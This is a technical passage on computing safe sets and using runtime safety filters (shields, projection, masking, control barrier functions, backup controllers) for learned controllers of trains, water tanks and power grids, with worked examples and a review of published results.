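A plant can be within all its limits and already be certain to break one, like the fast train 10 metres from the end of its movement authority. With a formal requirement and a conformant model, engineers can calculate in advance which states these are.

A state is permitted if it satisfies the safety requirement now. The calculation finds which permitted states are also safe, meaning that the controller can keep satisfying the requirement from there. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen et al., 2026) defines a safe set as a set of permitted states within which the controller can always keep the plant. If the controller can do this with no time limit, the set is control-invariant. A plant can have many such sets. For a train, one very small set contains only states in which it is standing still with its brakes on. Engineers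 want the largest set because it leaves the policy the most freedom. An action is safe if every state it could lead to is in the set.

### Deleting states until nothing changes

For a model with finitely many states, a computer can find the largest safe set by elimination. It starts with all permitted states, deletes every state that has no action certain to stay inside the remaining set, and repeats this until a round deletes nothing:

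$$S_0 = \{\text{permitted states}\}, \qquad S_{k+1} = \{\, s \in S_k : \mathrm{Post}(s,a) \subseteq S_k \text{ for some action } a \,\}.$$

$\mathrm{Post}(s,a)$ contains every state that can follow action $a$ in state $s$ under the model. The final set is a fixed point, because another round would leave it unchanged.

Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank whose level must stay between 1 and 99 litres. Each second, 1 to 2 litres flow in if the inlet valve is open, and 0 to 1 litre flows out whether it is open or closed. In whole litres, the level therefore rises by 0 to 2 per second with the valve open and falls by 0 or 1 with it closed. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. A state consists of the water level, the valve's setting and the number of seconds (0, 1 or 2) before the valve may change again, which gives 594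 permitted states.

The first round deletes the states in which the valve has to stay open and the level is 98 or 99, because the next second could add 2 litres. It also deletes those in which the valve has to stay closed and the level is 1. The second round deletes the states with two seconds of forced opening left and a level of 96 or 97, because these could lead to a state deleted in the first round. For the same reason, it deletes the state with two seconds of forced closure left and a level of 2. The third round deletes nothing, so 585 states remain.

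Opening the valve can add 6 litres before the controller may close it again, so opening it is safe only at levels up to 93. Closing it can lower the level by 3 litres, so closing it is safe only at levels of 4 or more. Alshiekh and colleagues report the same two thresholds for their version of the model, which has 602 states.

The remaining states form a safe set because each has an action that keeps the plant in the set. This is the largest safe set because the algorithm deletes a state only when every action could lead to a forbidden state or to one already deleted. The algorithm terminates because there are finitely many states and every round except the last deletes at least one.

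Stopping the calculation early can leave unsafe states in the set. After one round, the set for the water tank still includes a level of 97 with the valve forced to stay open for two more seconds, and from there the tank can overflow. Engineers can use the set only after the last round, or after proving in some other way that it is invariant.

The model must also include every transition the plant can make. For a continuous plant, engineers divide the range of each variable into intervals and treat each combination of intervals, called a cell, as one state. $\mathrm{Post}$ must then contain every cell that the plant could reach from any point in the starting cell. Some tools only sample these transitions, which is faster but does not prove that none are missing. In the scheme of Alshiekh and colleagues, the controller counts as having won as soon as the plant does something the model excludes.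 If the model excludes burst pipes, for example, the calculation does not require the controller to do anything in particular after a pipe bursts.

When the model contains probabilities, each state has a lowest achievable probability of ever reaching a forbidden state. The usual way to calculate it is value iteration, but *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) points out that this method approaches the answer from below, whereas a guarantee needs an upper bound. Suppose even the best action carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of failure at every step, indefinitely. After 100 rounds, value iteration gives a risk of 9.5%, but the true probability of eventual failure is 100%. The paper therefore uses variants of the algorithm that also bound the answer from above.

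In a plant where some risk is unavoidable at every step, a limit on the probability of ever failing rules out every state. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed horizon instead. The method keeps a state only if some policy can hold the system inside the current set for $N$ steps with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, and repeats the deletion as before. It also estimates the transition probabilities from data. The statistical guarantee applies to a set chosen before anyone looks at the data, but the search for a fixed point uses the same data repeatedly, so Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues call the result a candidate until a separate argument certifies it.

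### The distance a train needs before it may accelerate

A train has two state variables, its speed $v$ and the distance $d$ to the point where it must be able to stop. This point may be the end of its movement authority or the rear of the train ahead. Let $b$ be the braking rate that engineers can guarantee in the worst permitted conditions. The permitted states are those with $d \ge 0$.

With one decision per second, round $k$ deletes the states from which the train would pass the stopping point within $k$ seconds even under full braking. For a train at 20 m/s with $b = 1.0$ m/s², the required distance is 19.5 metres after the first round, 87.5 after the fifth, 150 after the tenth and 200 after the twentieth, by which time the train has stopped. Further rounds change nothing for this speed. In general, a state is safe if

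$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

The state after one control cycle $T$ of acceleration at $a$ must still satisfy this inequality, which gives the condition for accelerating from the previous section:

$$d \ge vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 + \frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b}.$$

With $v = 20$ m/s, $a = 0.5$ m/s², $b = 1.0$ m/s² and $T = 1$ s, the first two terms are 20 and 0.25 metres. The braking distance from 20.5 m/s is about 210 metres, so the total is about 230 metres. Holding the speed for one cycle requires 220 metres. The train must therefore brake at 210 metres from the stopping point, may hold its speed at 225 metres, and may accelerate at about 230 metres or more.

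Suppose the engineers can guarantee only $b = 0.6$ m/s², perhaps because of wet leaves on the rails. The braking distance rises to about 350 metres and the total to about 370. The train may brake as well as before on most days, but the proof cannot rely on that.

The weaker braking guarantee lowers theoretical throughput by a quarter. If each train is 200 metres long and follows the one ahead at the smallest distance that permits acceleration, the fronts of successive trains are 430 metres apart in the first case and 570 in the second. At 20 m/s, trains pass about 21.5 and 28.5 seconds apart, which gives 167 and 126 trains an hour.

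These illustrative numbers are for an open line without stations and assume that the train ahead could stop on the spot. Station stops are usually the main limit on real capacity, since a train that stands at a platform for 40 seconds blocks it for longer than either spacing.

### Methods for continuous plants

The train's safe set has a simple formula because full braking is obviously the best response to danger. For most plants, nobody can write down such a formula. Dividing the states into cells works only for systems with few variables, since splitting each of six variables into 100 intervals already produces a trillion cells. Researchers have developed several other methods, which differ in what they require and what they prove.

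Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates the largest safe set for a plant described by differential equations. The engineers choose a function $l(x)$ that is negative in forbidden states and measures the distance from them elsewhere. The method then computes

$$V(x) = \sup_{u} \, \min_{\tau \ge 0} \, l(x(\tau)),$$

which is the smallest margin the plant will ever have if the controller acts as well as it can from state $x$. If $V(x)$ is negative, no control can prevent a violation, so the states with $V(x) \ge 0$ form the largest safe set. For the train, $l$ is the remaining distance $d$. The margin is smallest when the train comes to rest, so $V = d - v^2/(2b)$. A train at 20 m/s with 225 metres left and $b = 1.0$ m/s² has a value of 25 metres.

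In other cases, a computer solves a partial differential equation for $V$ on a mesh of points. It starts with $V = l$ and lengthens the time horizon until the values settle, much as the finite algorithm deletes states round by round. If there are disturbances, it assumes the worst one at every instant. Of the classical methods that Wang and colleagues compare, this one comes closest to the largest safe set, but it is practical only up to about six state variables. With six variables and 100 mesh points per variable, a single copy of $V$ takes 8 terabytes. A model of a power grid with four generators needs at least eight variables, a rotor angle and a speed for each generator. The mesh also introduces numerical error, which a strict proof would have to bound.

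Neural networks can store $V$ without a mesh. Feng (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, reports accurate results on benchmarks with up to 80 dimensions. But *ConDR* (2026) notes that a network matches the true $V$ only in the limit as its error goes to zero over the whole domain. Wherever the network overestimates $V$, the computed safe set may include unsafe states. *ConDR* proposes learning a function that errs toward underestimating $V$. Without a proof that it does so everywhere, a learned value function gives only a candidate safe set, like the sets that Hashimoto and colleagues estimate from data.

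A different approach is to fix the controller and the starting states, and enclose everything the plant could do over the next few seconds. The usual enclosing shape is a zonotope, a set of the form

$$\Big\{\, c + \sum_i \beta_i g_i \;:\; -1 \le \beta_i \le 1 \,\Big\},$$

where $c$ is the centre and the vectors $g_i$ determine the extent. In two dimensions, it is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel. A computer can stretch, rotate and add zonotopes cheaply even in hundreds of dimensions. At each time step it approximates the plant's equations by linear ones, moves the zonotope accordingly, and enlarges it to cover the approximation error and all permitted disturbances.

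If no enlarged shape touches the forbidden region, the plant cannot break its limits during that period. If one does, the plant may still be safe, because the overlap may come only from the enlargement. This excess tends to grow with time because each step starts from the previous enlarged shape. The proof covers only the chosen period, unless the final shape fits inside the set of starting states, in which case the same argument can be repeated indefinitely.

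Engineers can also propose a safe set and then check it. They choose a smooth function $h$ whose gradient is nonzero wherever $h = 0$, and take the set where $h \ge 0$, which must contain only permitted states. Wang and colleagues explain that, by Nagumo's theorem, engineers only need to check the edge of this set. If at every point with $h = 0$ some permitted control gives $\dot h \ge 0$, the controller can always keep the plant inside the set, and $h$ is called a barrier certificate. The next section describes how a controller can use it to correct actions.

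For the train with $b = 1.0$ m/s² and a top speed of 20 m/s, an engineer might try $h = d - 20v$. Under full braking, $\dot h = -v + 20$, which is never negative at the permitted speeds, so the certificate is valid. But it requires 400 metres at top speed, twice the distance the train needs. With $h = d - 15v$ the required distance would be 300 metres, but the check fails because $\dot h = -5$ at top speed. Every state in this larger set is safe, but this function cannot be used to prove this because the train can leave the set while braking.

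A Lyapunov function is a related certificate for a plant with a given controller. Like the energy of a damped pendulum, it decreases along every trajectory until the plant settles. If all states below some value of the function are permitted, they form a safe set. The function therefore proves both safety and stability, which makes it harder to find.

Checking a certificate means proving an inequality at infinitely many points. If the equations are polynomials, a computer can try to write the relevant expression as a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. For example, $x^2 - 2x + 2$ equals $(x-1)^2 + 1$. For a polynomial of degree four, the search uses a matrix with 10 rows for 3 variables and 5,151 rows for 100. *Safe Control of Semi-Explicit Differential-Algebraic Systems* (2026) applies this technique to power-flow equations by replacing the sine and cosine of the voltage angle with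 new variables. In its two-bus power example, one bus has a fixed voltage, and the method keeps the other bus's voltage between 0.9 and 1.1 times nominal.

A theorem prover such as KeYmaera X can leave the braking rate as a symbol, as in the adaptive train shield, so one proof covers every positive value. But someone usually has to supply the invariant, here $v^2 \le 2bd$, and sometimes guide the proof by hand. The review *Hybrid dynamical systems modeling of power systems* (2025) describes the theorem provers and model checkers designed for discrete operations as not directly applicable to grids, whose models mix continuous motion with switching. Differential dynamic logic handles this mixture, but the obstacle is size, since the train proofs involve a handful of variables and a grid model has hundreds.

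| Method | What the engineers supply | What it proves | Size reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion on a finite model | A finite model that includes every possible transition | The largest safe set of that model, with no time limit | A few variables, since the number of cells grows exponentially |
| Hamilton-Jacobi on a mesh | Differential equations, bounds on control and disturbance, distance function | The largest safe set, apart from numerical error | About six state variables |
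| Hamilton-Jacobi with a neural network | The same, or in some versions only a simulator | Nothing without a further check | Benchmarks with up to 80 dimensions |
| Enclosed reachable sets | Equations, a fixed controller, starting states, disturbance bounds | No violation from those states during a fixed period | Test grids with 30 and 39 buses |
| Barrier or Lyapunov certificate | Equations and a candidate function | The candidate's set is safe, with no time limit | A two-bus grid in the sum-of-squares example |
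| Theorem proving | A symbolic model and usually an invariant | Safety for all parameter values that meet the stated conditions | Models with a handful of variables, such as one train |

### What researchers have verified for power grids

Most formal results for grids come from enclosed reachable sets. According to Albustami and colleagues, Althoff and Krogh developed the basic algorithm for models that combine differential and algebraic equations, and applied it to the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard test network. In 2014 Althoff extended the work to the IEEE 30-bus system. Without simplifying the model, he showed that the method could verify transient stability (whether the generators stay synchronised after a disturbance), the effects of varying renewable production, and limits on bus voltages. Later work splits a grid into parts and assumes bounds on what passes between them, which keeps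 each calculation small.

The calculations have also become faster. *Reachability Analysis for Power Systems with Heterogeneous Resources via Jordan Transformation* (2026) reports sets guaranteed to contain every state the IEEE 39-bus system can reach under bounded changes in load and generation. Computing these sets for several seconds of behaviour took about 0.1 seconds, less than repeated simulation takes. The Jordan transformation is a tool for linear equations, so the guarantee presumably applies to a linear model of the grid. Extending it to a real grid would still require a bound on the difference between the grid and the model.

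None of the earlier studies that Albustami and colleagues review includes a safety filter in the verified system. Their June 2026 paper aims to include one by computing bounds that enclose the combined behaviour of the full grid model and their set-point filter.

Its contributions include an exact test of whether a barrier can be enforced in a given state. The barrier condition is linear in the set-points, so it is easiest to satisfy with each set-point at one end of its permitted range. If the condition fails at those settings under the worst disturbance, no permitted command can guarantee it. The test is exact only for one barrier at a time, because two barriers may each pass it and still require opposite changes to the same set-point.

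Albustami and colleagues report two certified cases. In the four-generator Kundur network, they raised all loads by 2% within 0.4 seconds and proved that the generator voltages stay within 5% of nominal for 1.5 seconds. In the 39-bus system, they raised the loads by 2% within 0.8 seconds and proved that the speeds of all ten generators stay within 0.5 Hz for 2.5 seconds. Both proofs allow a 1% error in the load forecast. The second proof took about 8 minutes and left a margin of 0.4 Hz, so the disturbance used only a fifth of the permitted band.

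These proofs cover a much narrower range of disturbances than the theorem behind the filter. The theorem covers any load whose changes, rates of change and higher derivatives stay within certain bounds. In the Kundur voltage case, these bounds would allow the load to swing by about 4,000 times its nominal value within 1.5 seconds. No grid could survive that, so Albustami and colleagues verified only small deviations from a forecast.

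The proofs also do not account for the filter's corrections. The software can represent the filter either as making no corrections during the period or as outputting any command within the permitted range. An enclosure computed with the second representation would hold for any learned policy that sends its commands through the same channels and limits. But it would also include the effects of the worst command in the range, so a proof based on it can succeed only when the grid does not need the filter.

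The filter matters most when the grid is under stress, but Albustami and colleagues have only simulations for those conditions, not a proof. When they raised the loads in the 39-bus system by 15%, the filter reduced the worst voltage violation by a factor of 5.6 but did not eliminate it. When they raised the loads by 20%, the simulation collapsed after 2.6 seconds without the filter and ran to the end with it, although some voltages left the permitted band. In both cases the generators' set-points had too little range to enforce the limits, so the theorem's conditions did not hold.

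The voltage requirement in the 39-bus simulations also covers only seven buses. Albustami and colleagues excluded two generator buses that started outside the permitted band, and all buses without a generator because those had no local means of control. The theorem further requires the set-points to influence each barrier throughout the region of operation, and the researchers checked this at 30 sampled points.

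Network size also limits the method. Preparing the symbolic equations took seconds for the Kundur network, which has about 60 algebraic variables, and minutes for the 39-bus system, which has about 170. For a 140-bus network with about 600 variables, it did not finish in a practical time. National transmission grids have thousands of buses. For now, a learned controller for such a grid would have to rely on proofs about small regions, and these proofs would assume conditions in the rest of the network that someone else must guarantee.

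### Plants that can stop and plants that cannot

The train's safe set is easy to calculate partly because a stopped train stays safe for as long as its brakes hold. Standstill is a state of rest, meaning that the plant can remain in it indefinitely without further decisions. Any state from which the train can stop in time is therefore also safe indefinitely. At 20 m/s with $b = 1.0$ m/s², checking this requires predicting only 20 seconds ahead.

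A state of rest also leaves engineers less to calculate beforehand. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts offline verification, which must cover every admissible state, with online verification, which identifies safe actions only for the current state. For a train, the online check can be a short prediction that ends at standstill. But Krasowski warns that a poorly specified requirement may leave a car at an urban intersection, for example, with standstill as the only action the verifier can approve. Very pessimistic bounds on a train's brakes would cause the same problem.

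A power grid has no safe shutdown state, because disconnecting every customer would cause the blackout that the controller is meant to prevent. While customers are connected, generation has to match their demand at every moment. Suppose a 50 Hz grid suddenly loses 5% of its generation, and its rotating machines store enough energy to supply the full load for 5 seconds. If nothing responds, the frequency falls by 0.25 Hz per second and reaches the limit of 0.5 Hz below normal after two seconds. Operators can disconnect some customers to restore the balance, but they then have to keep the rest of the grid balanced.

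The safe set for a grid has to be a region in which operation can continue. Albustami and colleagues show that a steady operating point within the limits satisfies the starting conditions of their theorem, but this point moves as loads change throughout the day. A proof that covers 2.5 seconds also does not guarantee safety after that. To extend it, engineers would have to show that the grid ends the period in a state from which another proof can start, and repeat this for all the loads and network configurations that may follow.

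Many process plants lie between these cases because they can come to rest only after a long shutdown. After a reactor's feed valve closes, the remaining material continues to react and produce heat. Suppose the reactor from the first section needs cooling for two hours after its feed stops. The circuit can lower the tank's water level by 0.3 metres every 15 minutes, or 2.4 metres in two hours. If the requirement includes a safe shutdown after the pump fails, the tank must hold at least 3.4 metres of water when the shutdown begins. Under the 1.6-metre rule, which was sufficient with a working pump, the level could fall below its limit within 45 minutes.

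## Checking and correcting each action at runtime

Once engineers have computed a safe set, a safety filter can enforce it at runtime by changing any proposed action that could take the plant out of the set. If the plant starts in the safe set and the model is conformant, at least one safe action exists in every cycle, so the filter always keeps the plant in the set, whatever action the policy proposes.

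This argument leaves open which safe action the filter should send. It also assumes that the filter can find one in time.

### Replacement, projection and masking

Suppose any pump speed from 40% to 100% is safe at the cooling tank's current level, and the policy outputs 20%. Krasowski and colleagues sort the possible corrections into replacement, projection and masking. They write $\varphi(s,a) = 1$ if the filter can verify that action $a$ is safe in state $s$, and 0 otherwise.

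Replacement discards an unsafe proposal and sends an action $\psi(s)$ that does not depend on it:

$$a^{\varphi} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \varphi(s,a) = 1,\\ \psi(s) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The replacement can be a fixed fail-safe action, which for the tank is 100% speed, or a random choice from the safe actions, here any speed between 40% and 100%. With a fail-safe action, the filter never has to compute the whole set of safe actions. In Alshiekh and colleagues' shield, the policy can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield sends the highest-ranked safe one.

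Projection sends the safe action nearest to the proposal, which for the tank is 40%:

$$a^{\varphi} = \arg\min_{\hat a} \|\hat a - a\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi(s,\hat a) = 1.$$

Correcting a proposed action as little as possible requires a meaningful measure of distance between actions. Pump speeds have such a measure, but it is much less clear how far opening one power line is from opening another.

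Masking removes the unsafe actions before the policy chooses. If the policy assigns a probability to each action on a finite list, the mask sets the unsafe ones to zero and rescales the rest:

$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \varphi(s,a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)}.$$

If a policy gives three switching actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first is unsafe, the mask removes it and rescales the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. For a continuous action, the mask can shrink the whole range to fit within the safe limits. If safe pump speeds run from 40% to 100%, a proposed speed of 20% becomes 52%, which is 20% of the way along the safe range. Proposals that were already safe also change (80% becomes 88%), and the policy has to learn on the new scale.

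Könighofer and colleagues call masking "pre-shielding" and the other two "post-shielding". A post-shield is easy to add to an existing policy because it only overwrites actions. A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, though several common algorithms have versions that do. It also has to test every available action in every cycle, whereas replacement with a fail-safe action tests only the proposed action.

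### Which correction works best

Krasowski and colleagues published the first experimental comparison of all three. It is now several years old and covers only two small simulated plants, an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor with six state variables that moves in a vertical plane and must hover at a fixed point despite random disturbances. They trained policies with five variants of standard algorithms (TD3, SAC, DQN, and PPO with either continuous or discrete actions), using ten random seeds for each. All the filters used the same precomputed safe set.

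None of the filtered policies broke a limit, while the unfiltered ones kept doing so even after their training had converged. On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the highest average reward and intervened least. Krasowski and colleagues attribute projection's weaker results partly to its choosing actions on the boundary of the safe set. This often leaves fewer safe actions in the next cycle, and hardly any after several unsafe proposals in a row. Rounding errors near the boundary also sometimes made the optimisation problem unsolvable. Random replacement mostly picks actions away from the boundary and makes the policy explore more widely. Masking was also at a disadvantage, because their version could represent the safe actions only as a box with the same centre as the full range, which leaves out many safe actions.

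Subtracting a constant penalty from the reward at each intervention was enough to improve both replacement and projection. This gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, and beat the average of the unfiltered policies.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, explain why a penalty helps. With projection, pump speeds of 10%, 20% and 30% all become 40% and earn the same reward, so the learning algorithm gets no signal that 30% was closer to safe. A penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and corrected actions counters this problem, which they call action aliasing, by making the rewards differ. They tested the penalty on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and a building's energy system, where the policy had to balance indoor temperature against electricity costs. It usually helped, but with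 one of the two algorithms it slightly lowered the return on the navigation task, where the best route runs close to the obstacles. The same could happen on a busy railway or a heavily loaded grid, where the most profitable operation is close to the limits.

Masking has improved since the first comparison. In *Excluding the Irrelevant*, Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024) designed masks for safe sets that are zonotopes, the shapes that reachability tools use. Their ray mask pulls every action towards the centre of the set until it fits. With their generator mask, the policy chooses the coefficients $\beta_i$ of the zonotope instead of the action itself, so every resulting action lies inside the set. The table gives the average return after training with the PPO algorithm (higher is better).

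| Task | Share of actions allowed | No filter | Random replacement | Ray mask | Generator mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot avoiding an obstacle | 70% | −71.0 | −60.2 | −20.5 | 18.6 |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 28% | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.25 |
| Quadrotor in space | 25% | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 |
| Walking robot with a power limit | 8% | 1.2 | 235 | 1,942 | 1,444 |

On the quadrotors, the methods hardly differ. Stolz and colleagues suggest that masking beats replacement when the safe set is not too small, but the walking robot does not fit that pattern. Its limit is on battery power rather than safety and is the same in every state, which may make it easier to learn with a mask. Training the walking robot with a third mask, which samples only from the allowed part of the policy's distribution, takes about 170 times as long as unfiltered training, so they left that mask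 out of the walking robot experiment.

The ranking therefore depends on the task, and none of these tasks resembles a large grid or a railway. Krasowski and colleagues found 47 studies of provably safe reinforcement learning in their survey, of which six concerned power systems, all in simulation. In one of the six, Ceusters and colleagues managed a system with several forms of energy and got better results from replacing unsafe actions with a fail-safe action than with a random one, although random replacement did best on the quadrotor. For infrastructure, the choice of method probably depends less on these scores than on what the engineers can compute. If they have a verified fail-safe action but no description of the whole safe set, replacement is the only one of the three methods they can use.

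### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

A control barrier function turns the safe set into a limit on each step. Let $\rho$ be the loading of the busiest line as a fraction of its limit, and let $h = 1 - \rho$ be the remaining margin. The filter requires

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1 - \alpha)\,h(s_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of the margin that one step may use. At a loading of 90%, the margin is 0.10. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the next margin must be at least 0.08, so the next loading may be at most 92%. The step after that may reach 93.6%, and the tenth 98.9%. The permitted increases keep shrinking and never reach the limit.

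Suppose the policy proposes to raise a generator's output by 20 megawatts, and each megawatt adds 0.2 percentage points to the line's loading. The loading would rise to 94%, so the filter cuts the increase to 10 megawatts. If demand could add another percentage point during the step, the filter permits only 5 megawatts.

For a plant that changes continuously, the filter limits the rate $\dot h$ instead. If the equations of motion have the form $\dot s = m(s) + b(s)\,a$, the condition becomes

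$$\nabla h(s)\cdot\big(m(s) + b(s)\,a\big) \ge -\alpha\,h(s).$$

This constraint is linear in the action, so projection becomes a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly and reliably. The method suits generators and valves but does not transfer directly to switches, because opening a line immediately shifts its load onto neighbouring lines.

A small $\alpha$ makes the filter intervene early, even when the loading could safely approach the limit faster. With $\alpha = 1$, the filter checks only that the next loading is at most 100%, which may leave too little time to respond.

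No choice of $\alpha$ makes the filter safe if $h$ is a poor measure of danger. Suppose demand can add four points to the loading in one step, while the generator can remove only one. At a loading of 99%, the next loading could be 102% whatever the filter does. The margin $1 - \rho$ is therefore not a valid barrier function for this grid. A function is valid only if, in every state where it is zero or positive, some available action satisfies the condition. For a train, the remaining distance minus the braking distance passes this test, while the remaining distance alone does not. A grid needs a function that accounts for how quickly its generators can respond. Krasowski and colleagues list the difficulty of finding such functions as the method's main drawback.

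### Predictive filters and backup controllers

A predictive safety filter does without a formula for the safe set. In each cycle it searches for a plan of $L$ actions that starts as close as possible to the proposal and ends somewhere known to be safe:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{L-1}} \|a_0 - a\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_{l+1} = f(s_l,a_l),\quad s_l \text{ permitted},\quad s_L \in M.$$

The terminal set $M$ is a small safe set with a simple controller that keeps the plant inside it. For a train, $M$ can be the states in which the train is stopped with the brakes on. The filter sends the first action of the plan and repeats the search in the next cycle.

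If the model predicts the plant exactly, the filter always has an action to send. After the first action of a plan, the remaining actions still lead to $M$, where the simple controller takes over, so the filter can continue with the old plan when a new search fails. If there are disturbances, the filter has to find a plan that works for every disturbance in the model, not just for one predicted trajectory. The horizon also has to be long enough for a plan to reach $M$. With a 10-second horizon and a braking rate of 1 metre per second squared, the filter could never find a plan for a train travelling faster than 10 metres per second, even on an empty line.

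The review *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains that the predictive filter moves the computing effort from before operation to each control cycle. In each cycle it solves a control problem over the whole horizon, while a filter based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability only looks up a stored value, and one based on a barrier function solves a problem with a single one-step constraint.

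Model predictive shielding needs less computation because it simulates a fixed backup controller instead of searching for a plan. For the train, it simulates one second of the proposed acceleration followed by full braking. If the simulated train stops in time, the shield allows the proposed acceleration. Otherwise, it brakes immediately. Here too, one simulation doesn't prove that a plant with disturbances is safe unless it represents the worst case.

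The backup controller also determines how much freedom the policy has. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review of three such designs, finds that all of them evaluate the policy short-sightedly, through the backup manoeuvre. Suppose a policy could relieve an overloaded line within one step by reconnecting a substation, while the backup controller can only reduce generation slowly. The filter then keeps the line's load low enough for the backup controller to manage, so the policy cannot run the line at a higher load even though it could relieve an overload faster.

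The Simplex architecture is the simplest arrangement of this kind. It combines a high-performance controller, a verified backup controller and switching logic. When the plant approaches the edge of the region from which the backup can keep it safe, the switching logic gives the backup full control instead of correcting single actions. The tank's 1.6-metre rule is an example, with full-speed pumping as the backup. Engineers only have to verify the backup and the switching logic, which are much smaller than the network, although a later section shows that certification requirements for both are demanding.

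Designers also have to decide when the learned policy regains control from the backup controller. If this happens as soon as the water level reaches 1.6 metres, a policy that tends to keep the level low will switch the pump off again and trigger the backup soon afterwards. The level stays safe, but the pump starts and stops far more often than its makers intended. Waiting until the level reaches 2 metres reduces the wear, but requires more pumping when electricity is expensive.

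### When the filter is late or finds nothing

A filter can compute a correct action too late for it to be safe. If the train's filter takes 0.3 seconds, a train at 20 metres per second travels 6 metres before the new command takes effect, and the safety proof must account for that distance. Computation takes longer for a grid that must survive the loss of any one line. Testing ten candidate actions on a network of 200 lines takes about 2,000 power-flow calculations, or 20 seconds per decision at 10 milliseconds each. That is fast enough for an operator who acts every few minutes but too slow for a voltage regulator. A filter therefore needs a deadline and a stored action to send if it misses that deadline, such as the next step of the last valid plan.

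A search can also end without finding a safe action, and the right response depends on the reason. Sometimes a safe action exists but the solver fails to find it. Krasowski and colleagues encountered this problem with projection, and recommend reusing the previous solution or switching to a fail-safe controller. The safety guarantee still holds if the reused solution or the controller has its own proof.

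The problem is more serious if the plant has left the safe set, for example because a disturbance exceeded the model's bounds, since there may then be no safe action. Könighofer and colleagues point out that nobody can compute a shield where no safe action exists, and that the practical answer is to lower the requirement if possible. A grid controller might drop the requirement that the network survive a further failure and only try to end the present overload. If that also fails, it might disconnect some customers. Engineers have to decide the order of these steps before the system goes into operation, because the filter will need them when the plant is under the most stress. A filter that sends the least bad action it can find may still help, but the original guarantee no longer covers the result.

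### Why looking one step ahead is no proof

Some filters simulate the proposed action for one step and accept it if the next state is within the limits. This resembles the checks above but leaves out the safe set. In the hot-water tank of Alshiekh and colleagues, opening the valve is safe only at levels up to 93 litres. A one-step check would also let the policy open it at 95 litres, because the next level is at most 97. By the time the check predicts an overflow, no action can prevent it because the valve still has to stay open.

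Looking three steps ahead would be enough for this tank. A train at 20 metres per second would need to look 20 seconds ahead, and for a grid the right number may be unknown. A one-step check is enough if it tests whether the next state is in the safe set, rather than whether it is within the limits. The filters in the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues work this way, and all the looking ahead was done when the safe set was computed.

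Probabilistic shields have a similar weakness. Könighofer and colleagues describe a system in which action A is harmless, action B fails with a probability of 10%, and the requirement allows a total risk of 10% over four steps. A shield could allow B at the first step because the policy can still meet the requirement by choosing A from then on. If the shield repeats this check at every step without counting the risk already taken, the policy can choose B four times, with a total risk of 34%. The shield therefore has to track the accumulated risk, as the adaptive train shield does with its safety budget.

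### One-step shields in simulated power grids

An April 2026 preprint by Gitesh Malik, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, shows what a one-step check can and cannot do on a grid. In Grid2Op, a widely used grid simulator, Malik's shield simulates one step of each proposed action and vetoes the action if any line would exceed its limit. According to the appendix, the shield replaces a vetoed action with doing nothing. The preprint presents this as a hard constraint that holds regardless of how good the policy is.

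Malik's own results contradict that claim. In a test on a small grid, he forced a line out of service and averaged the results over 20 episodes of at most 200 steps. With an ordinary learned policy and no shield, the episodes lasted about 50 steps, and peak loading averaged 1.21 times the limit. The shield extended the episodes to 158 steps, but peak loading still averaged 1.14 times the limit. One likely reason is that doing nothing is unsafe when a line is already overloaded. The shield never verifies that its fallback is safe, so the argument at the start of this section does not apply.

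A two-level policy with the shield lasted all 200 steps, with an average peak of 0.85. The shield intervened only once every four episodes on average, so the policy probably accounts for most of this result. A test on a larger grid gives little evidence about whether the shield helps, because all four variants that Malik compared reached the 200-step cap, including the unshielded ordinary policy. That policy's average peak was 0.88, against 0.87 for the full system.

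The preprint is weak evidence. It has a single author and contains drafting errors, including a leftover instruction to replace the figures. It gives the shield's threshold as 1.0 in one place and 0.98 in another. The shield searches for the nearest safe action in the main text but has a different design in the appendix. The larger grid is described once as having 59 lines and once as having 118 buses, which is inconsistent because a connected network of 118 buses needs at least 117 lines.

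Other grid studies take more precautions but do not supply the missing proof. *RL2Grid* counts line overloads as costs during learning, which makes them soft constraints. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) tests for more than Malik's shield does. One version of its controller simulates the ten actions that its neural network ranks highest, both with the grid intact and after the loss of single lines. It chooses the action with the lowest worst-case loading. If every candidate would overload a line after some failure, it chooses the action with the lowest loading on the intact grid.

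This is a sensible way to lower the requirement when nothing meets it, but it still checks only the immediate result of each action. The test also excludes line 93, because losing it inevitably causes cascading failures within three steps. A proof for this grid would have to either include a way to prevent that cascade, perhaps by keeping the load on line 93 low beforehand, or state that it does not cover the loss of this line. The theorem of Albustami and colleagues is still the strongest formal basis for a grid filter, but its certified cases do not include the filter's corrections.

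### A railway shield that depends on a camera

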